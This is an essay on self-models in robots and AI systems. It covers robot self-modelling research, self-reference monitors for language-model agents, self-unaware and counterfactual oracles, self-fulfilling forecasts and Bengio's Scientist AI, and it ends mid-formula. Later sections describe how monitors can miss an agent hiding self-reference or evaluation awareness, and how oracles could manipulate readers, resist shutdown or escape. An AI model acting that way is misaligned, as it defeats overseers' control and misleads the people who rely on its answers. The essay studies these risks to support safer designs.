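In 2006 researchers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that worked out its own structure. It had eight motorised joints and no description of how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated arrangement of limbs that would explain the tilt. It then made the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, and revised them using the result. Choosing movements this way led to the correct structure more often than making the same number of random movements. After 16 rounds the robot used the best model to devise a way of walking forward.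 When the researchers removed the lower part of a leg, the robot repeated the process, inferred that the leg was shorter, and devised a new gait.

Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, replaced the simulated limbs with a neural network that only estimates how far a given point in space is from an arm's surface, based on the arm's four joint angles. They trained it on 7,888 observations from five depth cameras while a real arm moved at random. The network takes up 1.1 MB and is accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace. In 100 simulated tasks with an obstacle, a planner that used the network produced 95 paths it classed as collision-free, and 92 of those avoided collisions.

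The same network can diagnose faults. When the researchers unplugged one motor, its joint stayed at 90°. The system searched for the joint angles that best explained the arm's current shape. One angle was always about 90°, whatever the command, which identified the broken motor. When they attached a plastic stick instead, all the inferred angles matched the commands, so the arm's shape must have changed. Fifty new observations and about eight minutes of retraining were enough to update the model. A machine can evidently report that its own motor is broken even if it represents nothing about itself except how its shape depends on four joint angles.

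Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, reduced a similar model to 333 KB using a single ordinary camera, and retrained it after bending part of the arm. The model depended on clean silhouettes of the robot against a white background, according to *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025), which adds steps for removing noise and picking the robot out of a cluttered scene. The white background meant that people had already done some of the work of separating the robot from its world. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) uses a first-person camera instead of an outside one. A legged robot learns to predict its movement from its motor commands and the camera, and detects damage when the prediction and the actual movement differ.

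Soft robots are harder to model because they bend everywhere and their materials weaken with use. In *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to represent how each point on a robot's body moves when each motor command changes slightly. They trained it on two to three hours of video of the robot executing random commands. The system closed a rigid robotic hand with errors below 3° per joint and 4 mm at each fingertip. They also hung 350 g of weights on a soft platform, which made it tilt visibly, but the platform still came within about 7 mm of its target without retraining. The model has no term for the weights, but the controller used the camera to detect when the platform was off course and kept correcting it. Without this feedback, the system might have needed a bigger self-model.

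*Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) makes the self-model explicit. Engineers specify which parts connect to which, and the system estimates the position and direction of each joint's axis from its own movements. On a real six-joint arm, the median error in predicting the gripper's position was 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated standard model. An engineer could read all of the kinematic part of this self-model and confirm that it contains nothing about training, which nobody can yet do for a large network. Inspecting the self-model's images is not enough to judge its accuracy, however, because two versions of a simulated arm produced images of similar quality but had average errors of 34.2 mm and 2.5 mm.

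A humanoid robot seems at first to go further than any of these. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a system to pick out a 29-joint robot's own body in scenes that also contained a person or an identical robot. The system learned this from timing, without being told which body was the robot's, because the robot's joint angles at a given moment match one of the bodies visible then and usually match none visible at another moment. It chose correctly over 99.5% of the time. The silhouettes it chose were then used to train a three-dimensional body model, which the robot used to reach and light a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts.

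The humanoid can in a sense identify which body is its own, but its answer means only that one body moves in step with certain joint readings. Nothing in the system represents being a robot, let alone a trained one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two general models that newer ones have since replaced, show the opposite combination on the same test. Both can explain at length how people train AI, but they scored between 43% and 63% when given the images and the joint angles, where guessing would score 50%. A system can therefore have knowledge of its own body or knowledge of AI without having the other.

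Keeping them separate within one machine could be harder. Suppose the humanoid had "Unit 7" painted on its chest and also ran a language model that could read. It would then learn its name by finding its own body in the picture, and the name would connect it to everything the company's documents say about Unit 7. A harmless body model would have connected third-person self-knowledge to first-person self-knowledge.

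| Robot | What its self-model represents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, 2006 | How the limbs connect and how long they are | Accurate friction |
| Four-joint arm, 2021 | The space the arm fills at any set of joint angles | Forces, speed, delay |
| Soft and rigid robots, 2024 | How each point moves when a motor command changes | Loads, except through their visible effects |
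| Six-joint arm, 2026 | The position and direction of each joint's axis, and how the arm looks | Forces, motor strength |
| Humanoid, 2026 | Which visible body matches the joint angles, and the space it fills | Gravity, contact, balance |

The omissions in the table limit what these models can do. The humanoid can copy a person's whole-body pose only while something holds it up, because standing requires a model of gravity and contact. Adding that physics would still leave the model at the level of body and dynamics. None of these models contains facts about training, because none receives any. Their small size is not the reason, since 333 KB could hold the sentence "I am an AI in training" thousands of times.

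The body model is less visible in *LocoFormer* (2025), a single walking policy for many different robots. It can control bodies it has never encountered and adapt to locked or damaged limbs without training on them. It does this by keeping a long record of its recent experience, whereas earlier policies kept only a few hundred milliseconds. Anything it infers about its current body is in the network's internal activity, which engineers cannot read like a list of joint axes. To conclude that it models only its body and dynamics, they have to rely on the fact that its inputs concern movement.

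### Keeping the body model outside the learned part

Engineers can also write the body model themselves and keep it in a separate module, so that the learned part need not discover it. Take an arm with an upper section of 0.5 m and a forearm of 0.4 m. The learned part looks at the camera image and asks for the gripper to go to a point 0.7 m from the shoulder. A planner, which is ordinary code with nothing learned in it, looks up the two lengths and calculates how far the elbow must bend from straight:

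cos θ = (0.7² − 0.5² − 0.4²) / (2 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2, so θ ≈ 78°.

The planner checks that the elbow can bend that far and that the arm will not hit the shelf. It then sends the motor commands and reports that the arm has arrived. The arm spans only 0.9 m, so if the learned part requests a point 1 m away, the planner reports that the point is out of reach. The learned part receives only these reports and the next image. It could work out the arm's length from enough requests, but its task doesn't require this.

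The planner can also handle delay. It can hold the memory of pending commands that the cart's controller needed, and measure how long each command takes to have an effect. If the boxes are moving, the planner can give the learned part the time at which the gripper would arrive.

Wear is more difficult because it makes the engineers' description wrong. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) distinguishes two cases. With an actuation bias, a joint goes to a slightly wrong angle and its sensor reports that angle correctly, so the planner can find the fault by comparing the command with the reading. With a wrongly zeroed sensor, the movement is off by the same amount as the reading, so the reading still matches the command. If the elbow sensor is off by 3°, the gripper, 0.4 m further along, misses its target by about 2 cm while the planner reports success. Only the camera shows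 the miss. If the learned part is the only part that uses the camera, it has to infer the offset, and so it again contains a low-level self-model.

That inference can take place in a small add-on. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) attaches a module to a frozen policy, meaning one whose training has finished. The module estimates the fault from recent commands and movements and adjusts the arm's next command. In *CAPABLE*, Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a correction helps across 28 tasks. When the fault was in a joint that the fault training had left out, a frozen policy succeeded 24.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 59.3% with an add-on that inferred from the robot's behaviour what its body could still do, but had no information about which joint was faulty. About four attempts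 in ten still failed, but everything the add-on had to infer was about the body.

A person can also supply the missing fact. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026), a model of a robot's motion receives a written description of the damage along with the robot's recent states and commands. The robot then doesn't have to diagnose itself, provided someone has noticed the damage. The drawback for confinement is that a channel for text about damage could also carry text about training.

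Some methods adjust a damaged robot's control directly, without a self-model, until it works again. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), these methods often depend on the damaged robot still moving much like the simulated one, whereas methods that rebuild a self-model can handle very large changes. A robot that must recover from greater damage without human repair therefore has to learn more about its own body.

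*Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete external body model so far, in a system where a general AI model, a frozen GPT-6, plans the movements of a real robot arm. The body model comes mainly from one recording of the arm putting bread in a basket. Before moving the arm, GPT-6 can query the body model to find out which way the gripper must travel to shift the camera's view in a given direction, where the tip of a held pen is, or whether the arm can follow a path without getting stuck. If the evidence does not cover the question, the body model returns "unknown". A separate program checks each movement again before executing it.

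The body model treats temporary and permanent facts differently. How the gripper is holding the pen is a temporary fact, which a new grip cancels without changing the stored shape of the fingers. If new measurements change the estimated shape of the fingers, the system retests any lesson that depended on the old estimate against the original observations behind it before using the lesson.

GPT-6 completed 12 of 16 trials with this system and 4 of 16 with a standard one. The tasks were placing a toy duck in a box, pushing an apple, writing a digit and pouring water. The new system did better on all four tasks, but with only four trials per task on one robot arm, the exact success rates mean little. The body model may not explain all of the improvement, because the new system also included a separate verifier that had to confirm success before a task could end.

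The verifier also makes this a poor example of confinement. A trial's success depends partly on the verifier's judgement and on a limit of 30 to 100 rounds of reasoning, neither of which is a fact about the arm. A planner could do better if it had a model of how the verifier decides or tracked how many rounds remained. The system also supplies body knowledge, which confinement allows, to a general model trained on a great deal of text about AI. A confined design would have to combine the external body model with a learned part that contains much less knowledge.

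It is uncertain how well that combination would work. Lou and colleagues also tried two policies trained on robot data. The better one placed the duck in 19 of 20 attempts, but it pushed the apple correctly in only 2 of 20 and never succeeded at writing or pouring. Neither policy had the external body model, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would have helped.

### Checking a language-model agent for self-reference

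A language-model agent may have no body to model, and its training text is full of facts about AI. A 2023 proposal for "selfless" agents therefore aims to keep self-knowledge out of the agent's working thoughts rather than out of its training text. The agent would be unable to grasp that the computation producing it happens somewhere in the physical world and so, according to the proposal, could not plan to protect that computation.

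Each time the model produces text, a fresh call to the same model checks whether the text refers to the model itself. If it does, the program discards the text and tries again. This check alone would miss an agent that protected itself without saying so, for example by deciding to prevent internet outages, so a separate call explains every action, and the explanation goes through the same check. The results go into a long-term memory that the agent can add to but never edit. The program inspects the memory after every action and shuts the agent down if it finds a self-reference.

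The check requires at least one extra model call, usually a short one, for every ordinary call. If it rejected one text in ten, the agent would need about 1.1 attempts per step and as many checks. The author considers this acceptable, particularly in systems that already generate a hundred answers and take a vote, since they could choose the most popular answer that passes. A reader of the proposal pointed out a more serious drawback, that the agent could no longer think about its own thinking. It could not note, for instance, that it keeps making the same mistake.

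One argument is that repeated inspection makes a self-reference in memory less and less likely to survive. If each inspection had an independent 50% chance of catching it, only about one in a thousand self-references would survive ten inspections. But the inspections are not independent, because the same model is likely to make the same mistake about the same sentence each time. The chance of a false alarm also grows with every new entry. If each entry had a 0.1% chance of triggering one, the agent would have only a 37% chance of still running after 1,000 actions.

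The author left testing to future work, and later evidence about language models is discouraging. Opus 4.6 usually recognised the UK institute's evaluations but rarely mentioned this in its output, and checking only the model's text cannot reveal what the model leaves out. Even a perfect check would not stop the agent from seeking power to accomplish its task, or from building another agent without the restriction, a loophole Hubinger also found in STEM AI.

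The author concedes that a selfless agent is not much use in a system that has a body or deals with several other agents. Appliances and cars need to model themselves in many situations. The check is too broad for them because it does not distinguish between kinds of self-model, and the cart's controller cannot work without the self-reference "my last command has not taken effect yet". Other agents are a problem because they can talk about the selfless agent. Anyone who tries to switch it off gives it a reason to record that intention, and the record refers to the agent. An opponent could therefore make it shut itself down by telling it about itself. For these reasons, the author suggests using it as a component. A robot that cannot program could pass coding jobs to a selfless code writer and shield it from everyone else, while keeping whatever self-model the robot's own work required.

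## The case that a predictor without a body needs no model of itself

An agent designed to lack a self-model still acts, so its builders have to keep checking whether it has formed one. It might be easier to start from a system that only predicts. Such a system has no arm to position and no motor commands in transit, so its task may give it nothing about itself to model. This argument holds up well as long as the predictions don't affect the events they describe, but it weakens when people read the predictions and act on them.

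### The self-unaware oracle

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposed a system that builds a model of the world by taking in something like all the data on the internet and learning to predict hidden parts of it from the rest. The system is self-unaware if that model gives no special status to the system, any part of it, or any of its consequences. The system may still appear in the model as an ordinary object. If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from the news that an AI project is using that supercomputer, and even predict what the project will do next, but nothing in the model identifies the project as "me". It can have any amount of third-person self-knowledge without any first-person self-knowledge. Byrnes compared this to Hume's point that you can't derive an "ought" from an "is".

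A system like this can't treat a question as addressed to it, so ordinary code has to query the world-model for the user. To look for a cancer cure, the code searches for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers one in the next ten years. It writes the scenario to disk and stops. People then read the scenario, and if it describes a university team combining two therapies, they try that combination.

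After a success like that, newspapers would cover the oracle widely, and the coverage would become part of its data. If the next query asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the most likely scenario in which one is found might be that some scientists in Mexico ask their oracle. The answer would then depend on the system's rough model of itself. To avoid this, Byrnes suggested asking for a cure found by a group with no access to any AI oracle.

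He thought the design was about as safe as anyone could hope for. Plans to manipulate readers or resist shutdown include the system's own output as a step, so a system that doesn't represent its output can't make them. He did see a more ordinary danger, which is that a scenario could leave out the fact that the cure also starts a plague. He argued that follow-up questions about side effects should catch most of these omissions, because the answers might be wrong but would not be manipulative.

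Replying to critics, Byrnes distinguished optimization inside an algorithm from optimization through causes in the physical world. A chess program's search for good moves also switches transistors and gives off faint radio waves, but the program compares moves only by their effects on the board, so it never picks a move for its radio waves. Seizing a power grid to avoid being turned off would require a machine to search through physical causes, starting from its own actions. Byrnes accepted that useful physical side effects could still build up by accident and repetition, much as bacteria adapt without foresight, but he considered this process far easier to control than planning.

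### What the critics disputed

One commenter replied that a system often predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world. Byrnes had given two examples of self-unaware systems, a future descendant of GPT-2 and an algorithm resembling the human neocortex. The commenter thought both could easily become self-aware, and said the second sounded like a description of a human. The commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but said that nobody knows how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a system will turn out to be one.

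Byrnes's remaining example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no real computer can run. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. He had claimed that the resulting world-model would never include the statement that it was a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction. After the exchange, he added a correction that the hypercomputer selects a predictive program, and that it is "not so obvious" whether the selected program is self-unaware. The same distinction between an algorithm and what it produces applies to neural networks. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, is a short and well-understood algorithm with no self-model, but that is little evidence about whether the network it produces has one.

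Another commenter suggested that removing every feedback loop that carries information about the system would be enough, but doubted that anyone could do it. The commenter had worked at a company that sold advertising insights and removed personal details from its data before exporting it from the EU. The data met the legal standard, but the company later found it could still narrow a record down to about three people. An influential oracle would leave traces in far more places, including every price that moved because of its answers.

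Byrnes agreed, and proposed isolating the system's record of its own operations. The system needs that record, as well as data about what followed those operations, to learn that its outputs have effects. Engineers might label some variables as knowledge of the world and others as information about the computation, then verify that the two never mix. Byrnes admitted that he was still trying to understand how to program this. How to do it is especially unclear for a trained network, because its internal variables don't come with labels.

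A third criticism, from embedded agency, was that the boundary between an algorithm and its hardware exists only in our models. A commenter recalled a program that won a competition by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same machine ran out, although it had no information about other programs. This is a fair objection to the idea that ignorance prevents all harm. But the program repeated its accident because winning was rewarded, and not every kind of training would reinforce such an accident. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes (2021) points out that gradient descent normally calculates how each weight affects the error according to the program as written. If a computation happened to corrupt the memory in a way that improved the recorded score, the calculation would not include that effect, so gradient descent would be as likely to remove the computation as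 to keep it, whereas trial and error would keep it.

By then Byrnes had given up on self-unawareness as a requirement. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, written weeks after the original proposal, he called it "entirely unnecessary" and suspected that it would make the world-model worse, since a system benefits from knowing how it came to believe something. For example, a system that can't tell that six reports came from one source may treat them as six independent pieces of evidence. He relied instead on rules for training and use. Developers would fix the data and its order in advance, lock the model after training, use it only to answer questions, and ask only about worlds without advanced AI. He later lost interest in pure predictors as a route to human-level AI because he came to think that reaching it probably requires reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

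In 2021 he also wrote that "self-awareness" had been the wrong term. He cared about whether any step in the computation happens because of that step's expected effects outside the algorithm. Engineers could give a predictor data on its own internal activity and train it to predict that activity too. The predictor would learn a lot about itself but might still never choose a step because of the step's effect on the world.

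### When there is nothing to steer

The control argument doesn't apply to a predictor of this kind, as the cart with the delayed commands shows. Suppose engineers record a thousand runs of the cart, with every position and command, and train a network to predict the next position. The network needs the command from two steps earlier, just as the controller did, but that command came from another machine and is already in the recording. The network's predictions can't change the cart's recorded path, so the network has no plant to regulate.

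The regulator theorems therefore don't apply to the network, and neither does the result of Richens and colleagues, which requires goals that take several steps. The network may need an excellent model of carts, and a network trained on text may need an excellent model of people, but neither task requires a network to model itself.

Byrnes calls this kind of training "postdiction" because the system guesses at something already settled. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3 to guess the next word in text that people had already written. After a wrong guess, the update moves the network towards weights that would have done better on that word. Training does not reward a tendency to make future text more predictable, so later updates are as likely to remove that tendency as to strengthen it.

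Even a predictor without a body can pick up information about its hardware. If a computer took longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0, and the timings reached the network, the network would learn to use them. That would be a low-level self-model in a system that supposedly has no body. Byrnes thought ordinary security measures could prevent such leaks, which seems right, at least for leaks that engineers find.

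A harder problem is that training on fixed data doesn't determine how the system will behave later. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, note that historical data contains no cases in which the oracle's own answer changed the outcome. One network might forecast the world as it will be once people have read the forecast, while another might forecast it as if no forecast had been given. Both could get the same score in training, so engineers can't tell from the score which one they have built.

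### A forecast that changes the outcome

Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of a run this month if nobody publishes a forecast. Depositors read the oracle's forecasts, and some withdraw their money if the number is high, so that a forecast of p makes the true chance

q = 0.2 + 0.7p.

An oracle trained on records from before anyone published such forecasts gives a run a 0.2 chance. Publishing that forecast raises the true chance to 0.34, so the forecast is 14 percentage points too low. A published forecast p is accurate only if p = 0.2 + 0.7p, which gives p = 2/3. The oracle can therefore be perfectly accurate only if its forecast makes a run more than three times as likely as it was.

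To reach 2/3 on the first attempt, the oracle has to account for the fact that depositors will read the number it is computing. That takes the kind of first-person self-knowledge that the self-unaware oracle lacks. The depositors have become what control theory calls a plant, the system being controlled, and the forecast is the control input.

The oracle could also get there more slowly. Suppose it covers thousands of similar banks and its engineers retrain it every month on the previous month's results. Its forecasts go from 0.2 to 0.34, then to 0.438 and 0.507, and reach about 0.65 after ten rounds. None of these versions needs a model of its own influence. An oracle with only third-person self-knowledge could also get closer. If it knew that depositors listen to a certain forecaster in Mexico who usually says 0.3, but didn't know that it was that forecaster, it would predict 0.2 + 0.7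 × 0.3 = 0.41. The true chance would then be 0.487, because depositors would hear 0.41 instead of 0.3.

Accuracy is also not the same thing as a good score, once forecasts have effects. A common way to score a probability is to take the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. Normally the honest forecast has the lowest expected error. Here it doesn't:

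| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.244 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.100 |

A system that modelled its own influence and optimised only its score would report that a run was certain, and a run would follow nine times out of ten. It would be using the same self-knowledge that makes an accurate forecast possible. Trial-and-error training could produce the same report without any self-knowledge, because from any forecast above 0.375, each small increase lowers the expected error. Rubi and Johannes give some reason to expect an oracle trained on historical data to report its honest estimate instead, because working out which report would score best takes extra computation that doesn't improve the score on that data.

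Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate. Rubi and Johannes give the example of a trusted oracle for the stock market, where prices rise if it predicts a rise and fall if it predicts a fall. Accuracy alone can't determine which to predict, so something else in the system determines the forecast and therefore what happens to the market. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* also describes self-refuting prophecies, which become less likely because someone makes them. If drivers avoid a road whenever the oracle predicts a jam and crowd onto it whenever the oracle predicts none, no yes-or-no forecast can be correct.

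### Predict-O-Matic and the dualist reply

Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, explored these effects in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019), a story about a prediction machine trained by something like gradient descent. An engineer in the story reasons that the machine doesn't separate its answer from the event it expects, so it must treat the event as certain given that answer. Any self-fulfilling answer would then look perfect.

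John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that machine learning systems are dualists by default. A system given data about itself looks for patterns in it as it would in any other data. The Predict-O-Matic might appear in its own world-model as a thing that tends to predict well, but singling it out as "me" would need special code. It also can't use its answer as an input while still working it out. Maxwell contrasted it with a famous stock analyst who is about to call a share overvalued, realises that the column would make investors sell, and looks for a column that would still be true after people had read it. Plain prediction doesn't include that extra search.

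Maxwell saw a complication when the machine's next prediction matters to the question. The machine then has to simulate itself, and the simulated machine has to do the same. This never ends unless a cruder model replaces the simulation at some level. In the bank example, if that cruder model forecasts 0.2, the forecast rises through the same numbers as in the monthly retraining, with one level of simulation in place of each month. So a dualist machine with enough computing power can come close to the self-fulfilling forecast without identifying itself as the forecaster.

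In the comments, evhub argued that dualism wouldn't last. If the data contains enough about the predictor that it has to model itself, the network holds the same information twice, in the part that makes predictions and in its model of the world. Training favours simple networks, and a simpler network would use one part for both purposes, which amounts to having an ego. Maxwell answered that a compression program doesn't get better at compressing its own source code by being that program. The two never agreed. Evhub's argument seems weaker for a network trained only on fixed text, because that text can't describe the outputs of a network that doesn't exist yet, although it can describe those of its close predecessors.

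Lukas Finnveden probably found the main source of disagreement. Maxwell had in mind training on a fixed set of situations and outcomes. If developers instead let the machine make live predictions and train it on what happens next, it can change the data it is scored on, and training will favour versions that find self-fulfilling answers. Maxwell accepted that this sounded more like reinforcement learning and said it wasn't the design he was defending.

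Vanessa Kosoy's example shows how little intelligence the drift requires. Predicting A makes A happen 99% of the time, while predicting B makes B happen every time. The learner assumes its predictions have no effect. It tracks how often each outcome occurs and predicts each one that often. If it predicts B in 10% of rounds, B happens in 10.9% of them, so it starts predicting B slightly more, and in the long run it predicts only B.

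A predictor's third-person beliefs about itself can cause stranger problems. Bunthut imagined a Predict-O-Matic that believes the metal box on your desk always gives whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. You ask how likely your digital records are to last a hundred years. The machine works out what such a box would say, a number low enough to make you switch to paper. That number is self-fulfilling and therefore correct, so the machine gives it. Its answer makes the false belief true, although the machine never recognised that it was the box.

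Byrnes had considered a similar case involving paperclips and reasonably dismissed it as a bizarrely specific error. But people have written a lot about manipulative AI, so a predictor could plausibly pick up a milder belief of this sort from its data. Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, treats belief in superpredictors as one way even a dualist machine could go wrong.

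### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

If the trouble comes from people reading the answer, developers can score the oracle only when nobody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this a counterfactual oracle. After each answer, a random draw determines whether anyone will read it. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only afterwards. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure, and an automatic process later rewards the oracle for how closely its answer matched what happened.

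Let F be the quantity the oracle predicts, o its answer, and E the event that the answer is erased before anyone reads it. The reward is −(F − o)² if E happens and zero otherwise. The best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The answer can't influence F when E happens, and the reward depends on the answer only in that case, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating people. In the bank example, it would answer 0.2.

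That answer would be correct if nobody saw it, but the true chance after publication is still 0.34. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody read a prediction, the profit took a fixed value. When people did, the profit was 70% of that value plus 60% of the prediction. A company with a fixed value of 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. For that company, only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

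People often want the unread answer. A bank's managers, for example, can use the 20% to judge how sound the bank is. But the method is slow, because if one answer in a hundred is hidden, a thousand questions provide only about ten examples to learn from. It also requires questions that an automatic process can check. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment whenever the answer is hidden.

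The guarantee weakens further when there are other oracles. After an erasure, people still want the answer, and if they ask a second oracle the same question, the first may predict a world in which they have read the second's reply. Rubi and Johannes describe two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. In the bank example, each oracle would predict what happens if depositors see the other's forecast but not its own. Each therefore answers 0.2 plus 0.7 times the other's forecast. The only consistent pair of answers is 2/3 and 2/3, which is the same as the self-fulfilling forecast.

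Rubi and Johannes think the surest remedy would be an oracle that predicts a world where oracles can't exist, but they don't know how to train one. They would prefer an oracle unaware of its own existence, because it couldn't take its own consequences into account, but they doubt that developers could reliably make one. A system might infer its existence from a fact as simple as machines being able to make predictions, and removing such facts could hurt performance.

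Another option is to keep the self-reference in ordinary code, much as engineers can keep a robot's body model in a separate module. The code would query the predictor for the probability of a bank run if a trusted forecaster published 0.1, then 0.2, and so on, until it found a published number that matched the predicted probability. The predictor would need to model how depositors react to forecasts, but it would not need to identify itself as the forecaster. This approach requires data on how people reacted to earlier forecasters. If several numbers matched, somebody would have to choose between them.

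A counterfactual oracle can know exactly what it is, because the design doesn't depend on its ignorance. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a superintelligent system that would escape if it benefited from escaping, and they try to ensure that it wouldn't benefit.

### Language models that read their own words

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. This is a feedback loop, which is any path by which a system's outputs change the data it later receives. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that large language models can be understood as predictors of the world, so it matters whether this loop brings back the need for a self-model.

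Generating text from its own earlier output probably doesn't, by itself, require a language model to model itself. Suppose a model is writing a recipe and gives a 40% chance to the soup needing three vegetables. A human writer would already know the number, but here a random draw picks "three" and determines it. The model now has to list three vegetables, which it can do the same way it would continue a stranger's recipe. The cart's controller had to remember its pending commands, but a language model's previous tokens are all in its context, and it loses little by not knowing who wrote them.

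A predictor that can't tell AI writing from human writing would lose more accuracy if models and people continued their texts differently. One that notices a slip only language models make can better predict what follows, even without knowing which model wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues see safety problems in this situation, where a predictive model has to predict the output of other AI systems. A model that has learned to recognise AI writing has third-person self-knowledge about its own text, and may be close to recognising that text as its own. But when developers train it only on existing text, its guesses never alter that text, so the training still doesn't reward it for making that connection.

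Reinforcement learning changes this. Developers now commonly let a model write whole answers and reward it for the result. The first line of a proof then affects the reward through all the lines after it, so the model earns more reward if it chooses a method it can carry through. To do so, it has to represent, in some form, how likely it is to finish what it starts. This is like the warehouse robot's estimate of how often its gripper drops a box, and could in principle stay just as narrow. It is less likely to stay narrow if people or other models judge the answers, for the same reason as when a supervisor scores the robot's picks.

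The widest feedback loop involves people who read the model's predictions. Byrnes imagined traders secretly watching a model's predictions about share prices. When it predicts a rise, they buy, and the price goes up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing. The model is often wrong about falls but seldom about rises, so with continued training it stops predicting falls. Something similar could happen to a language model if developers keep training new versions on text and events that earlier versions influenced. Developers can prevent this by freezing the model or by keeping the effects of its answers out of its later data, though critics of the self-unaware oracle had good reason to think the second option very difficult. Byrnes also proposed giving the model information about what people did with its predictions, so that it could learn why the price rose. That would correct the forecasts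 by giving the model knowledge that his first design was meant to keep out.

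## The case for a predictor that may know about itself but has no stake in outcomes

The knowledge that lets an oracle forecast a bank run accurately would also let it choose the forecast that brings about the outcome it prefers. A designer can try to keep that knowledge out, or leave it in and try to ensure that the oracle has no preference among outcomes. Scientist AI, a design from a group led by the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, started closer to the first approach and has since moved to the second.

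### The first version

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, described a two-part system. A world model generates theories to explain observations, giving more weight to theories that are short and fit the observations well. An inference machine, a neural network, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates how probable the answer is, averaging over the theories. The system was meant to have "no built-in situational awareness" and no persistent goals.

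They argued that an agent needs a persistent state in which it tracks its goals and its place in the world. The inference machine has no such state. It starts afresh with each question, so the same question always gets the same answer.

A stateless network can't remember earlier questions, but it could still know about itself from facts stored in its weights. If its training data included news stories about Scientist AI, it could draw on them for every question. Bengio and colleagues also recognized that a hidden agent inside the network might infer its situation from the wording of a question. They proposed not mentioning the AI in the question, or stipulating that its answer would have no effect on the world.

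Users could also undo the design, a risk noted in the 2025 proposal. Someone could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do next to reach a goal, have a program carry out the answers, and add new observations to each question. That could turn the system into an agent and give it situational awareness. In the warehouse, the program's questions would soon begin with a long log of movements, boxes and supervisors' visits, which would serve as the memory that the network lacks.

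The post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* said the claim that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself was philosophically difficult. Other critics thought a system good at forming hypotheses would probably form some about itself. They also objected that forecasts for a world without the AI would be wrong about the world in which people use it, as in the bank example.

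By March 2026 the group had accepted that the predictor must understand its own effects. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) noted that this understanding may give the predictor an incentive to make its forecasts come true. They proposed asking, during training, only how probable an event would be if the system answered q, for many values of q. They added that getting accurate answers to such questions "remains an open problem".

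### What the 2026 predictor learns

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned this approach into a partly formal safety argument. The argument begins with the training data, which engineers would rewrite so that most of it records who said what. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society stated this on its website in 2025. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as facts. The truth of any other claim remains unknown, and the predictor has to consider it as one possible reason why somebody made the claim.

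Rewriting the training text is meant to stop the predictor from adopting the goals of the people who wrote it. A language model trained on letters from employees begging to keep their jobs learns to write such letters. The Scientist AI predictor should instead learn that employees wrote them, and estimate why. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting must achieve but do not provide a program that does it. They also want to train the predictor from scratch, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people.

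None of this removes self-knowledge. The warehouse documents would become records such as "the company's manual said that engineers retrain Unit 7 every Sunday", and a good predictor would conclude that the engineers probably do.

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior. This is the set of probabilities that results from starting with a prior, which favours simple explanations, and updating it on the data:

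P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n).

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, D_n is a fixed dataset of n records, and P_0 is the prior. The training objective reaches zero only if the predictor's answer matches the posterior for every question. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest because the prior and the evidence determine them, with no separate step for choosing what to report. An honest answer can still be wrong if the evidence is limited or misleading.

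The biggest change from 2025 is in how the predictor treats its own answers. The answer that the system releases is now a variable in the predictor's model of the world, as interest rates might be. Engineers must train the predictor to answer questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)),

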